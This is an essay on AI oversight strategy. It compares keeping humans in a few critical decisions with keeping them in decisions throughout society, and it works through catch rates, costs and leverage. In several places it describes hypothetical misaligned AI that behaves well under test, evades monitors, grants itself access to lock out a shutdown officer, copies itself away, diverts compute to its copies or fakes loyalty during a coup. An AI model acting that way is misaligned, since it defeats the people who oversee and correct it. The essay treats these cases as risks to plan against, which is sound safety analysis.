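# Keeping Humans in a Few Critical Decisions or in Decisions Throughout Society

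## Two ways of keeping humans in decisions

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and intervene. By this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe. Examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI-written scan report and a compliance officer who orders the hospital to retrain the model.

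Most oversight deals with ordinary faults, but it can also protect against an AI system whose aims are wrong in a way nobody has noticed. A society could set up that protection in two ways. It could keep people in a few positions where AI could do the most harm, or it could keep them making decisions nearly everywhere. The choice affects how much work AI can take over and what kind of mistake would make the whole safeguard fail.

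### Misalignment that no test has shown

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The misalignment is undetected when no test has shown it. Before a release, developers put the model into staged situations and watch for deception or sabotage, but the model may recognise that a situation is staged and behave well during the test.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and thought similar behaviour might remain undetected. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation in its own audits. Its researchers drew their main case studies from runs in which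 the model never mentioned being evaluated, but they say this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

This makes a clean test result less reassuring than it looks, though it is not evidence that any deployed model has hidden aims. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. A small chance of a very large harm is the usual reason to hedge, even though a hedge is a burden every year and helps only in a year when the harm occurs.

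### Why a person can serve as the hedge

A second AI system could check the first more cheaply and much faster than a person, but it may be too similar to the first to catch its mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, attributes the similarity to vendors training on overlapping public data and sometimes building on the same base model. If training left a hidden aim in one system, a checker with the same origins might have it too.

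Ghanem borrows a model from reliability theory that puts a value on independence. Let *b(x)* be the probability that the AI produces something harmful in situation *x*, and *t(x)* the probability that the checker misses it. Given the situation, the two err independently. The share of cases in which harm gets past both is then

P = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

that is, the product of the two average rates plus their covariance, a measure of how far both go wrong in the same situations. Suppose an AI errs harmfully in 10% of cases, and a reviewer misses 20% of the errors in an evenly drawn sample. If the two rates are unrelated, 2% of cases end in harm. Now suppose that half of all situations are easy and neither party ever fails there, while in the hard half the AI errs 20% of the time and the reviewer misses 40%. The averages have not moved, but harm gets through in 4% of cases. The catch rate,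 meaning the probability that a person stops a harmful decision that comes before them, is 60% in this second world. The evenly drawn sample would have put it at 80%.

People also resemble one another, and Ghanem grants that programmers with the same education make the same mistakes. The claim is only that a person and a model are produced by different processes, with different data and objectives, so their errors should covary less.

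*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with panels of three paid raters on 3,957 questions from eight safety-related datasets, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The panels got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Sonnet got 65.3%. On 12.7% of all the questions, the panels were right and Sonnet was wrong. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so a human panel added something that a second model did not.

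It is less clear how much this would add elsewhere. The researchers kept only datasets on which their screening models scored below 70%, so the 12.7% describes work that AI finds hard, and it must be smaller where models rarely err. Panels also did worse when they saw a short list of candidate answers from the model. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, these panels were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for unaided panels. The comparison is observational, so the list may not explain the whole drop. The result fits Ghanem's advice that reviewers form their own judgement before looking at the machine's.

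The other argument for keeping people in decisions concerns motive. A benefits officer or a general has no stake in an aim that a model happened to acquire in training, and so no reason to approve a harmful decision that serves it. This argument has much less empirical evidence behind it than the first. Shi and colleagues also used fixed questions, whereas a system with a hidden aim could choose the cases its reviewer is worst at judging, or try to manipulate the reviewer. People also have motives of their own, some of them dangerous.

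### The two strategies

A decision role is a position in which a person makes a decision or can stop one that an AI has made. The *concentrated strategy* keeps people in a small number of decision roles, chosen because decisions made there could cause the most harm. For example, a country might let AI systems approve loans, run hospitals, order stock and apply most regulations, while keeping a few dozen officials in decision roles. Companies would need these officials' approval before training a large new model, weapons would fire only on an officer's order, and a person would have to approve any treasury payment above a set sum.

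The case for keeping humans in a few critical decisions rests on leverage, the share of total expected harm that depends on a given decision. If leverage is very uneven, a few roles could cover most of the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues along these lines. A reviewer needs usable evidence, time to weigh it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome, and too many decisions can undermine all of these. It is therefore better to restrict what can happen without extra authorisation and to direct people's attention to the decisions with greater potential impact. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023) makes a related proposal that the AI itself ask for a person's approval before any consequential action.

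The *broad strategy* keeps people in decision roles across workplaces, public bodies, markets and politics. Clerks still decide benefit claims, doctors choose treatments, managers hire and fire, and voters elect governments whose ministers make decisions themselves. AI may advise all of them. Few of these decisions have much leverage individually, but together they may have a great deal.

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defends something close to this. It argues that direct supervision of every algorithmic decision is nearly impossible, so oversight has to be spread through society, with people in different roles able to recognise when to intervene. A forum post, *Keep humans in the loop*, adds that systems with people in them have some protection against coordination failures, in which everyone follows their own incentives to a result nobody wanted. Both sources argue for their claims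 without testing them. An advantage of the broad strategy is that nobody needs to know beforehand where the harm will come from. The concentrated strategy requires that knowledge, which is hard to get when misalignment is undetected.

Markets may not lead to either approach. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that competition will push firms toward having humans state the intent, machines execute it, and a shrinking, overstretched group of people answer for the results. Humans would then hold few roles, but nobody would have chosen those roles for their influence over outcomes.

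Public argument also does not divide neatly between the two. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a dispute that began in November 2026 over whether people should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected surrendering human free will to AI and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from beginning to end. He sees large gains from the second kind in driving, drug design and software, but would slow or stop it in some circumstances, such as when AI helps build its successors without adequate human supervision. This position gives up many human roles in the workplace but keeps close human oversight of AI development. It also insists on democratic control, which requires keeping millions of voters in their decision-making roles.

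### The number of roles and the control of AI

The number of human roles does not by itself determine how widely power is shared. A dozen approval roles could be split among rival bodies, such as a regulator, a court and a legislative committee with opposition members, each able to block the others. But a million clerks could all answer to one ruler who appoints and dismisses them and owns the AI that advises them.

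*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, addresses this second variable, control. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that reliance spreads power. An AI workforce loyal to one person would end that reliance. Forethought therefore wants governments to buy military AI from several providers and to make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. A state could adopt both rules under either strategy. Control also matters when misalignment goes undetected, because a leader might seize power with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. Forethought thinks such a coup could well succeed for a time, until the systems took power for themselves.

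*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), a computer science paper, formalizes the same concern by studying how to divide control over a sequence of decisions so that at least *k* agents are responsible whenever harm occurs. When reassigning the decisions can achieve this, *k* agents are enough, and a computer can find the assignment efficiently. In theory, a small group can therefore share responsibility properly. But the theorem only covers who controls each step, so two responsible officials could still believe the same false report.

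### Catching a decision and refusing to carry it out

People in decision roles can protect against bad decisions in two ways. They can catch a bad decision, which requires them to see it, understand it well enough and have the authority to stop it. Or they can refuse to carry it out. A soldier or a power-station engineer can block a decision this way without having reviewed it, as long as the action cannot go ahead without them.

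People's power to refuse depends on how much AI needs what they provide. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that people have bargaining power over AI only if they control something it cannot get elsewhere, and recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI systems use still requires humans. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people could lose their influence step by step as AI replaces their work. That concern is about the power to refuse at least as much as the ability to catch problems. An official with a veto over model training may be excellent at catching problems but, as one replaceable person, have little to withhold, whereas a dock workforce may catch few problems but be able to withhold labour that is hard to replace.

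### Failing all at once

A single point of failure is one person, office or system whose failure removes the whole safeguard. If every large training run needs one director's signature, whoever bribes, deceives or replaces that director removes human oversight of all those runs. Adding signatories helps only if one can fail without the others failing too.

Requiring more people to consent may not make a decision safer if they can fail through a shared cause, which is one event or influence that makes many people or safeguards fail together. Suppose a harmful order needs the consent of three officials, each of whom wrongly consents one time in five. If their errors are unrelated, all three consent in 0.8% of cases. But if one AI system briefs all of them and can mislead them together in 5% of cases, the figure cannot fall below 5%, however many officials the law adds. The briefing system is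 then a single point of failure that would not appear on an organisation chart.

Failures can have a shared cause even when the systems have no component in common. In an experiment that Ghanem cites, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson examined 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Clerks and doctors across a country could also make the same mistakes, even if nobody had connected them.

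Researchers have rarely, if ever, tested the two strategies against each other. A fair test would plant the same hidden fault in the AI systems of comparable organisations, place the human roles differently in each, and measure the resulting harm. The existing evidence comes from fields that measure different things. Reliability theorists study how often components fail together. Oversight experiments score a person or a panel on one question at a time, and writers on coups use history and scenarios to reason about who could seize power. Shi and colleagues' raters came from an online platform and had nothing to lose by disagreeing with a machine, unlike an officer who receives an order on a screen or a clerk with a queue of cases.

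## Counting protection against cost

Simple arithmetic can show when each strategy would be better. It needs three numbers for each decision role: the harm at stake, how often a person would catch it, and the cost of keeping a person there.

### What one role is worth

A person at a given decision prevents expected harm of

L × q

where *L* is the expected harm at stake and *q* is the catch rate. *L* already allows for the chance that nothing goes wrong. If an AI decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $50 million of damage, *L* is $50,000, and a reviewer who catches 40% of harmful decisions prevents $20,000 of harm on average. Dividing *L* by total expected harm gives the decision's leverage. The protection from a whole set of roles is then the sum of leverage times catch rate, provided that the roles do not affect one another.

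The cost, *c*, includes wages, delay, the good AI decisions that a person wrongly blocks, and the output lost wherever a person does the job worse than the AI would. That lost output matters most where people make the decision themselves, because a person who can only veto leaves most of the AI's work in place.

With a fixed budget, a planner should fill roles in order of L × q / c, the harm prevented per dollar. If the reviewer above costs $2,000, each dollar prevents $10 of harm. Another decision might put $500,000 at stake but be so technical that a reviewer costs $25,000 and catches only 10% of the harmful cases. Each dollar spent on that reviewer prevents $2 of harm, so the first role has priority even though its stakes are a tenth as large.

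Statisticians use a similar rule. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies firms that use AI to predict survey answers and pay people for real answers to correct the predictions. The best number of human answers for a question is proportional to the square root of its importance times its difficulty, divided by its cost. Difficulty is the variation in people's answers that the AI prediction doesn't explain.

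The gain from targeting depended on how much the questions differed. On a real survey of 68 questions, a method that learned each question's difficulty as it went matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer human answers. In cases the researchers constructed so that importance, cost and difficulty all varied together, targeting cut the error by up to 40%. But a survey firm learns which questions are hard from the answers it buys, while people reviewing a system that hides its aims may get no such signal until the harm occurs.

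### An example with 10,000 hours of review

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI systems make a million decisions a year for a government, and the government can pay for 10,000 hours of human review, about what six people work in a year.

Under the concentrated strategy, the reviewers spend 100 hours on each of the 100 decisions they consider most dangerous. If those decisions carry 60% of expected harm and the catch rate is 0.5, protection is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Under the broad strategy, they review every decision for 36 seconds each. If the catch rate falls to 0.02, protection is 2%.

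Let *x* be the share of harm that the chosen 100 decisions account for. Concentrated review prevents 0.5*x* of all harm and wide review prevents 0.02, so wide review prevents more only if *x* is below 0.04, or 4%. In general, the break-even share is the quick check's catch rate divided by the thorough check's.

One hundred decisions are only 0.01% of a million, so to account for 4% of the harm, they must be 400 times as dangerous as the average decision. If reviewers picked their 100 at random, they would expect to protect 0.005%, far less than the broad strategy's 2%, so the case for concentration depends on knowing which decisions are most dangerous.

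That knowledge can be quite poor, at least with these numbers. If the actual worst 100 decisions carry 60% of the harm, the reviewers' list has to capture only a fifteenth of that harm to break even. A carelessly made list would probably capture enough, but a list might not if a misaligned system has read it and can avoid the decisions on it.

The best use of the hours probably lies between the two extremes, since the hundredth hour on one decision probably adds little to the first ten. Reviewing 1,000 decisions for ten hours each might cover 80% of the harm with a catch rate of 0.4, which gives 32% protection. Spreading the same hours over 10,000 decisions might cover 90% of the harm but cut the catch rate to 0.2, which would lower protection to 18%.

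Some experimental evidence supports targeting, though the measured advantage is much smaller than the fifteenfold advantage in the example. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites work by Kale and colleagues on AI agents that misbehaved covertly. Sending people only the cases that an AI monitor flagged improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. This form of targeting also depends on the monitor not sharing the agent's aims.

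False alarms can cost more than the reviewers do. Jarmak points out that a 1% false alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions. Suppose each good decision that the government's reviewers wrongly block costs $200. Checking all million decisions would then cost about $2 million in false alarms, compared with $500,000 in wages at $50 an hour. If 1,000 of the decisions are harmful and the reviewers catch 2% of them, they stop 20, and block about 500 good decisions for each harmful one. Reviewers concentrated on the few critical decisions would expect to block only one good decision, though a delayed vaccine approval or bridge repair could cost far more than $200.

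### The cost of delay

Human work also limits how much faster AI can make a job. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, described this limit in 1967 for computers in which only part of a program could run faster. Applied to human roles, Amdahl's law is

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

where *h* is the share of the original working time that stays human and *s* is how much faster AI does the rest. Take a job that used to need 100 hours, and an AI that works 50 times as fast as people. If people keep 1% of the work, they take one hour and the AI takes about two, so the job finishes about 34 times sooner. If they keep 20%, they take 20 hours and the AI takes 1.6, for a speed-up of about 4.6.

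| Share of work that stays human | AI 50 times as fast | AI 500 times as fast | Infinitely fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 | 83 | 100 |
| 5% | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |

As AI gets faster, an organisation that keeps more human work falls further behind one that keeps less. When AI works at 50 times human speed, the organisation with 1% human work is about seven times as fast as the one with 20%. At 500 times human speed, it is about 17 times as fast, even though neither has added or removed people.

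*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example in which AI does a fifth of the original work 20 times faster, which speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235. The paper cautions that steps in real work can overlap, so the actual speedup depends on the chain of steps that have to wait for each other, competition for resources, and whether the right people are available.

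Delays complicate the comparison between the strategies. A country could keep thousands of clerks deciding a million benefit claims in parallel, and the main cost would be wages. But a single official can hold up an entire industry. If AI prepares a training run in a week and the official takes three weeks to approve it, the project takes four weeks, and it would still take three with an infinitely fast AI. Reviewing decisions after they take effect avoids the wait, but only makes sense for reversible decisions.

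Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, doubts that the human share will vanish as AI improves, provided some decisions still need human judgement. In Liang's model, people must state what they want, check the output and correct errors. A more capable AI reduces the human effort per decision, but doubling the size of a task still doubles the total human effort. Liang's simulations show the same pattern, as expected, since they use the model's own assumptions. Liang accepts that the pattern could break if AI learns during a task or if a machine can check the output.

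The model also helps determine how often people should check an AI's work. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job without error only 36.6% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% likely to be correct, a person must check at least every 22 steps. At 99.9% reliability, every 223 steps is enough. This calculation is sensible for independent, accidental errors but not for hidden aims, because a system could do thousands of steps perfectly and then cause harm at the one that serves its aim.

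### How competition removes people

If two firms build the same product with AI that is 50 times as fast as people, the firm that keeps 1% of the original work human finishes in three days, while the one that keeps 20% needs about three weeks. Unless customers or regulators value the extra human work, the slower firm has to cut human roles or lose sales. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that decision-makers at every level will face similar pressure, in government and culture as well as in the labour market.

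Firms also weigh harm differently from society, because a firm gains by keeping a role only if its own share of the harm prevented exceeds the cost. Suppose a role prevents $5 million of expected harm a year and costs $1 million. If the firm would pay for only 10% of the harm, keeping the role saves it $500,000, which is less than the role costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* derives the extreme case, in which nobody pays for unchecked failures and spending on checks falls to the minimum feasible level.

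In the same model, firms check less when their AI is better aligned. But a real firm has to act on how aligned its AI appears. If it fails to detect misalignment, it will cut its checks just as it would for a safe system. Liability for harm will not fully correct this if the firm expects no harm.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version at one software company. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output of code changes. By April 2026 the volume of changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them was only 1.5 times as high. The company kept up by bypassing human reviewers more often. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written human comments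 fell from 39% to about 21%.

The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, so the company may have gained more than it lost. But He and colleagues caution that such measures miss defects that surface later, and a hidden aim could go undetected even longer. The evidence also comes from a single company with an internal target and unusually generous AI budgets. It shows how quickly people can lose a reviewing role, but not what competition would force a firm to do.

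The same thing appears to be happening in AI development, where keeping people involved matters most under the concentrated strategy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

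Anthropic estimates that if its automated reviewer had read every change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is a good reason to add the reviewer, but not to remove the people who serve as a hedge against misalignment, since Claude both writes and reviews the code. To preserve some human understanding, Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody can explain a piece, work on it would stop until somebody can.

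Another response to the bottleneck is to involve people less often. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) accepts that human involvement is too slow for some urgent uses, but argues that AI can do most subtasks alone and consult people at critical decision points. It predicts that the best amount of human involvement will fall as AI improves. That is probably right for ordinary performance, but it is a flawed rule for hedging against misalignment, because a misaligned system could achieve a high success rate and be supervised less as a result.

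A rule that binds every competitor would remove much of the pressure. If all firms must wait three weeks for approval, the public still gets the product later, but no firm falls behind a less careful one. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or temporarily pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The main difficulty is verification, because training runs are easy to hide and a firm that secretly continued could take the lead.

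### What the formula leaves out

Ranking roles one at a time assumes that each role's value is independent of the others, which is often false. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (2022), a study of how to place sensors around a guarded site, counts only what a second sensor detects that the first one misses. If two reviewers in a row each independently catch half of all harmful decisions, together they catch 75%. The second adds 25 percentage points, though the simple formula would credit that role with 50. If both can fail for the same reason, the second adds even less.

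Some human roles provide protection only when other roles are also filled. Suppose that an AI can send a fraudulent payment through either of two offices. A reviewer in only one office prevents nothing, because the AI uses the other. Reviewers in both offices prevent half the fraud if each catches half of the fraudulent payments sent through their office. A planner who assessed each role separately would value both at zero and never fill either.

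The sensor study suggests that defenders facing an opponent who can see the defences should instead make the weakest path as strong as possible. In the government example, concentrated review catches nothing on its weakest path, the 999,900 unreviewed decisions. If a misaligned system could move all its harm into those decisions, protection would fall from 30% to zero, while the broad strategy would still give 2%. The importance of this weakness depends on how easily the system can move the harm. A missile launch has to pass through whoever controls the missiles, but a system trying to steal money may have thousands of payments to choose from.

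Averages can also hide a link between the size of a harm and the chance of catching it. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a similar formula used to rank American infrastructure by its risk of terrorist attack. Cox used a small example to show that correlations between the factors, which the formula omits, can reverse a ranking.

Human review has the same problem. Two roles can each have an average harm at stake of 10 and an average catch rate of 0.5, so the formula gives both a value of 5. If half the cases in each role have a harm of 20 and the rest have none, a reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful cases and flags 10% of the harmless ones prevents 9 units of harm per case on average. A reviewer who catches 10% of the harmful cases and flags 90% of the harmless ones prevents 1. A system that disguises its most damaging decisions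 makes its reviewers perform more like the second, and their average catch rate would not show the change.

Finally, expected harm doesn't distinguish a rare catastrophe from steady small losses with the same average. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $100 million a year. A country can budget for the annual loss and fix its causes as it learns, but it might never recover from losing $1 trillion. The probability of the catastrophe is also much harder to estimate. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be ten times as large and the ranking of roles could change completely.

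Even a long record without failures leaves such a probability uncertain. After 10,000 independent actions without a failure, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 3 in 10,000. If one failure could cost $10 billion, the expected harm could be as high as about $3 million per action. Jarmak therefore recommends that some irreversible actions with wide effects always need human approval, even after long routine success. A planner following this advice would fund those roles first and use L × q / c to divide the remaining money.

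## Which decisions carry the most risk

Anyone who wants to keep humans in only a few roles has to choose those roles, usually before anything has gone wrong. Nobody can directly measure a decision's leverage before the harm happens, but leverage tends to be higher when the decision is irreversible, shapes many later decisions, or controls force or resources.

### What gives a decision leverage

Undoing a bad decision limits how long it does damage. Suppose an AI system wrongly withholds $1 million a day in pensions, and a clerk notices after ten days. The state then owes pensioners $10 million and can repair most of the harm by paying them. Nobody can repair most of the harm from a missile strike or the release of an engineered virus. Most organisations rely on noticing and correcting mistakes, so human approval beforehand matters most for decisions whose mistakes can't be corrected afterwards.

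Decisions that shape later ones can spread a single mistake widely. An official who approves a bad eligibility rule for benefits may cause 200,000 mistakes once software applies it, compared with one mistake for approving a bad claim. An hour spent reviewing the rule can therefore protect far more people than an hour spent on a claim. The rule is also harder to review well, because it has not hurt anyone yet and the reviewer has to imagine how it could.

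Force and resources matter because an AI that controls a weapon, a bank account or a data centre needs less help from people to do harm. An AI that can only write reports has to persuade somebody before it can do much harm.

A decision can have all of these features and still contribute little to the risk from AI, because that risk also depends on how much of the work AI already does. If AI has no influence over a decision, keeping a person in it doesn't protect against misaligned AI, however destructive the decision could be.

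### AI development

People at an AI company decide whether to start a large training run, what behaviour to reward during training, and whether test results justify a release. They also decide how much of the next model's training code their AI agents may change.

If an AI model had a harmful aim, every copy of it would too, and a company that has trained a model once can run as many copies as its chips allow. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reported that Anthropic had analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026. If a hidden aim had caused harm in one of every million decisions, the agents would have taken about 1,000 harmful actions that month, all because of the same flaw in training.

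The person who approves a model's release could prevent all the harms a misaligned model would cause afterward. But if nobody has detected the misalignment, the test results look clean, so the approver may very rarely catch it. The approver protects more by using powers that do not depend on a failed test, such as limiting what a new model may do in its first months or refusing to let it alter its successor's training.

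The second of those powers matters because flaws could carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment could compound when AI builds its successors, "growing more frequent but less understood" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). If the rate of harmful actions doubled with each generation, it would be 32 times as high after five generations, and the 1,000 harmful actions a month would become 32,000 even if the company ran no more agents.

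AI already does much of this work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Led" means that AI did most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. This is the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At the highest level, AI works with no human involvement. IT之家 reported that none of the work Anthropic measured had reached that level, but that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

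To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. This is a practical way to measure a large company's work, but it relies on Claude to assess how much control people have handed to Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan that would partly address this problem by having outside evaluators work within the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and monitor such figures.

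The 26% is also a share of work, which may differ greatly from a share of influence over outcomes. If Claude led only routine debugging, people would still control nearly everything that matters. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, offers some support for this more reassuring reading. It found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. But those sessions cover users' coding in general, and a misaligned system could do damage through its decisions about how to do a task, for instance by writing a reward calculation that subtly favours its own aims.

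Claude is also getting better at choosing what to do. Anthropic tested it at difficult points in real research sessions, where a researcher had to pick the next step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As Claude's choices improve, researchers will have less reason to make these decisions themselves.

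### Security

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a person or program act on a computer system. Security staff decide which AI agents receive them, what each credential gives access to, and who can revoke them. Somebody also needs the authority to shut an agent down.

Decisions about who may grant access carry much more risk than decisions about a single account, such as whether an AI agent may read one person's mail. An agent that can grant access can give itself access to everything else, and could lock out the officer who was about to shut it down. Shutdown authority needs similar protection, since it is useless if the AI can revoke it or has already copied itself to a machine the officer doesn't control.

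Engineers might be able to guarantee some of this. *Engineering the future*, part of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues against building AI that surpasses people, proposes proving mathematically that a program has certain properties, such as that a human can shut it down. When the essay was written, this worked only for quite short programs and simple properties, although AI could help extend it.

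Software already makes most decisions to intervene at Anthropic. One monitor checks agents' actions before they happen and blocked about 21 in every million in August. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. IT之家 reported that about 50 of the highest-priority flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers.

Having software rank transcripts so that people read only the 50 that seem most dangerous resembles the concentrated strategy. It is hard to see how else a company could review a billion decisions in a month, since spending one minute on each would take about 120,000 full-time staff. But the 50 transcripts contain the worst behaviour only if the software can detect it.

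### Military command

The decision to launch nuclear weapons has every feature that raises leverage. Someone has to judge whether a warning of attack is real, whether to respond, and which targets to strike. Nobody can recall a missile in flight, and a mistaken launch could bring retaliation before anyone discovered the mistake.

AI could cause a nuclear launch without controlling a missile. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts about an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. The US or Chinese government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

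Sources disagree about how far AI has entered this work. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that militaries are adopting AI rapidly but not for nuclear decisions, which authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to give up. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, may order a launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, is more worried in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. It sees AI entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, all of which could affect how leaders interpret a warning.

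AI Frontiers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative could both be correct, because AI Frontiers is discussing the order to launch and the Nuclear Threat Initiative is discussing the information that reaches the person giving it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative draws partly on conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, where many of these uses of AI are already visible. That makes their spread to nuclear operations plausible but doesn't show how far they have spread. If AI Frontiers is right about the launch order, most of the nuclear risk from AI comes from its influence on what leaders believe.

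In conventional war, each decision usually has smaller consequences, but there are far more decisions. The US Defense Department distinguishes a person "in the loop", who must select and authorise specific targets, from one "on the loop", who can stop a weapon that would otherwise attack on its own. A person on the loop has much less control when attacks happen quickly. If 200 drones each choose a target within the same minute, their supervisor has an average of 0.3 seconds to review each one.

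### Resource allocation

People who allocate resources decide which projects get computing power, which ministries get money, and which companies get investment. Computing power matters especially for AI because it determines how many copies can run and how large the next model can be. A misaligned system advising on allocation could direct chips towards its own copies or towards a successor that shared its aims.

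Harm through budgets and capital would usually spread more slowly. A legislature can reverse a bad allocation the following year, though it can't recover money that a contractor has spent, and a factory may last for decades. The most influential decisions are often limits on what others can spend. For example, an AI system might invest a pension fund's $10 billion through 100,000 purchases of $100,000 each. A person approving each purchase may find nothing wrong with any of them, even as the system puts the whole fund into one company. A person could prevent this with one decision by limiting holdings in any company to 5% of the fund, provided that the system can't change the limit.

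There is less direct evidence of automation in spending decisions than in AI development. Trading software has long bought and sold shares without a person approving each order, usually within limits that people set. A study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks. That suggests people don't reserve important work for themselves, but those tasks may not have involved any spending.

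Anthropic now publishes how it divides computing power between AI development and safety research. Outsiders could use these figures to notice a large shift, though Anthropic cautions that safety research generally needs less computing power than training leading models, so the split doesn't directly measure effort. The figures also don't show which people or AI systems recommended the split.

### Three lists of decisions to keep human

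Proposed lists of decisions that should stay with humans differ greatly in length. In 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed requiring human approval for consequential actions, including sufficiently large transactions and anything that significantly affects a person, such as firing them. He thought the rule would already be useful when an AI assistant was about to spend its user's money or give their credentials to another website.

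Schulman wanted a person to have to understand the reasons for an action, its benefits and its drawbacks before approving it. The AI might have to teach them the background first, and could quiz them to check that they had understood.

Schulman's proposal has a serious weakness as a safeguard against undetected misalignment, because the AI itself enforces the limit. He was mainly addressing a future in which developers had kept alignment under control but competition still pushed decisions towards AI. A misaligned system might not consult the person, or might teach them a misleading lesson and then test them on it. An outside check, such as a bank refusing any large transfer without a human signature, would solve the first problem, but the second would remain unless the person had another source of information.

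Schulman expected strong pressure to abandon the rule because it would slow things down. But he thought its most serious flaw was that people would push to extend it to jobs that AI should be able to do. His example was the New York subway, which still had conductors because, he said, their union had lobbied for them. Every occupation could ask the government for similar protection, and society would lose many of the benefits of AI.

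If both pressures operated together, which human roles survived might depend little on how much harm they could prevent. Companies would fight hardest against approvals that delayed their most valuable projects, including new AI models. Well-organised workers would win approvals in their own jobs, where a mistake might do little damage. A country could end up with staff on every train but nobody with the power to stop a company from training an AI model. Publishing what harm each role could prevent would at least make that outcome easier to challenge.

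Governments have agreed on a much shorter list. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

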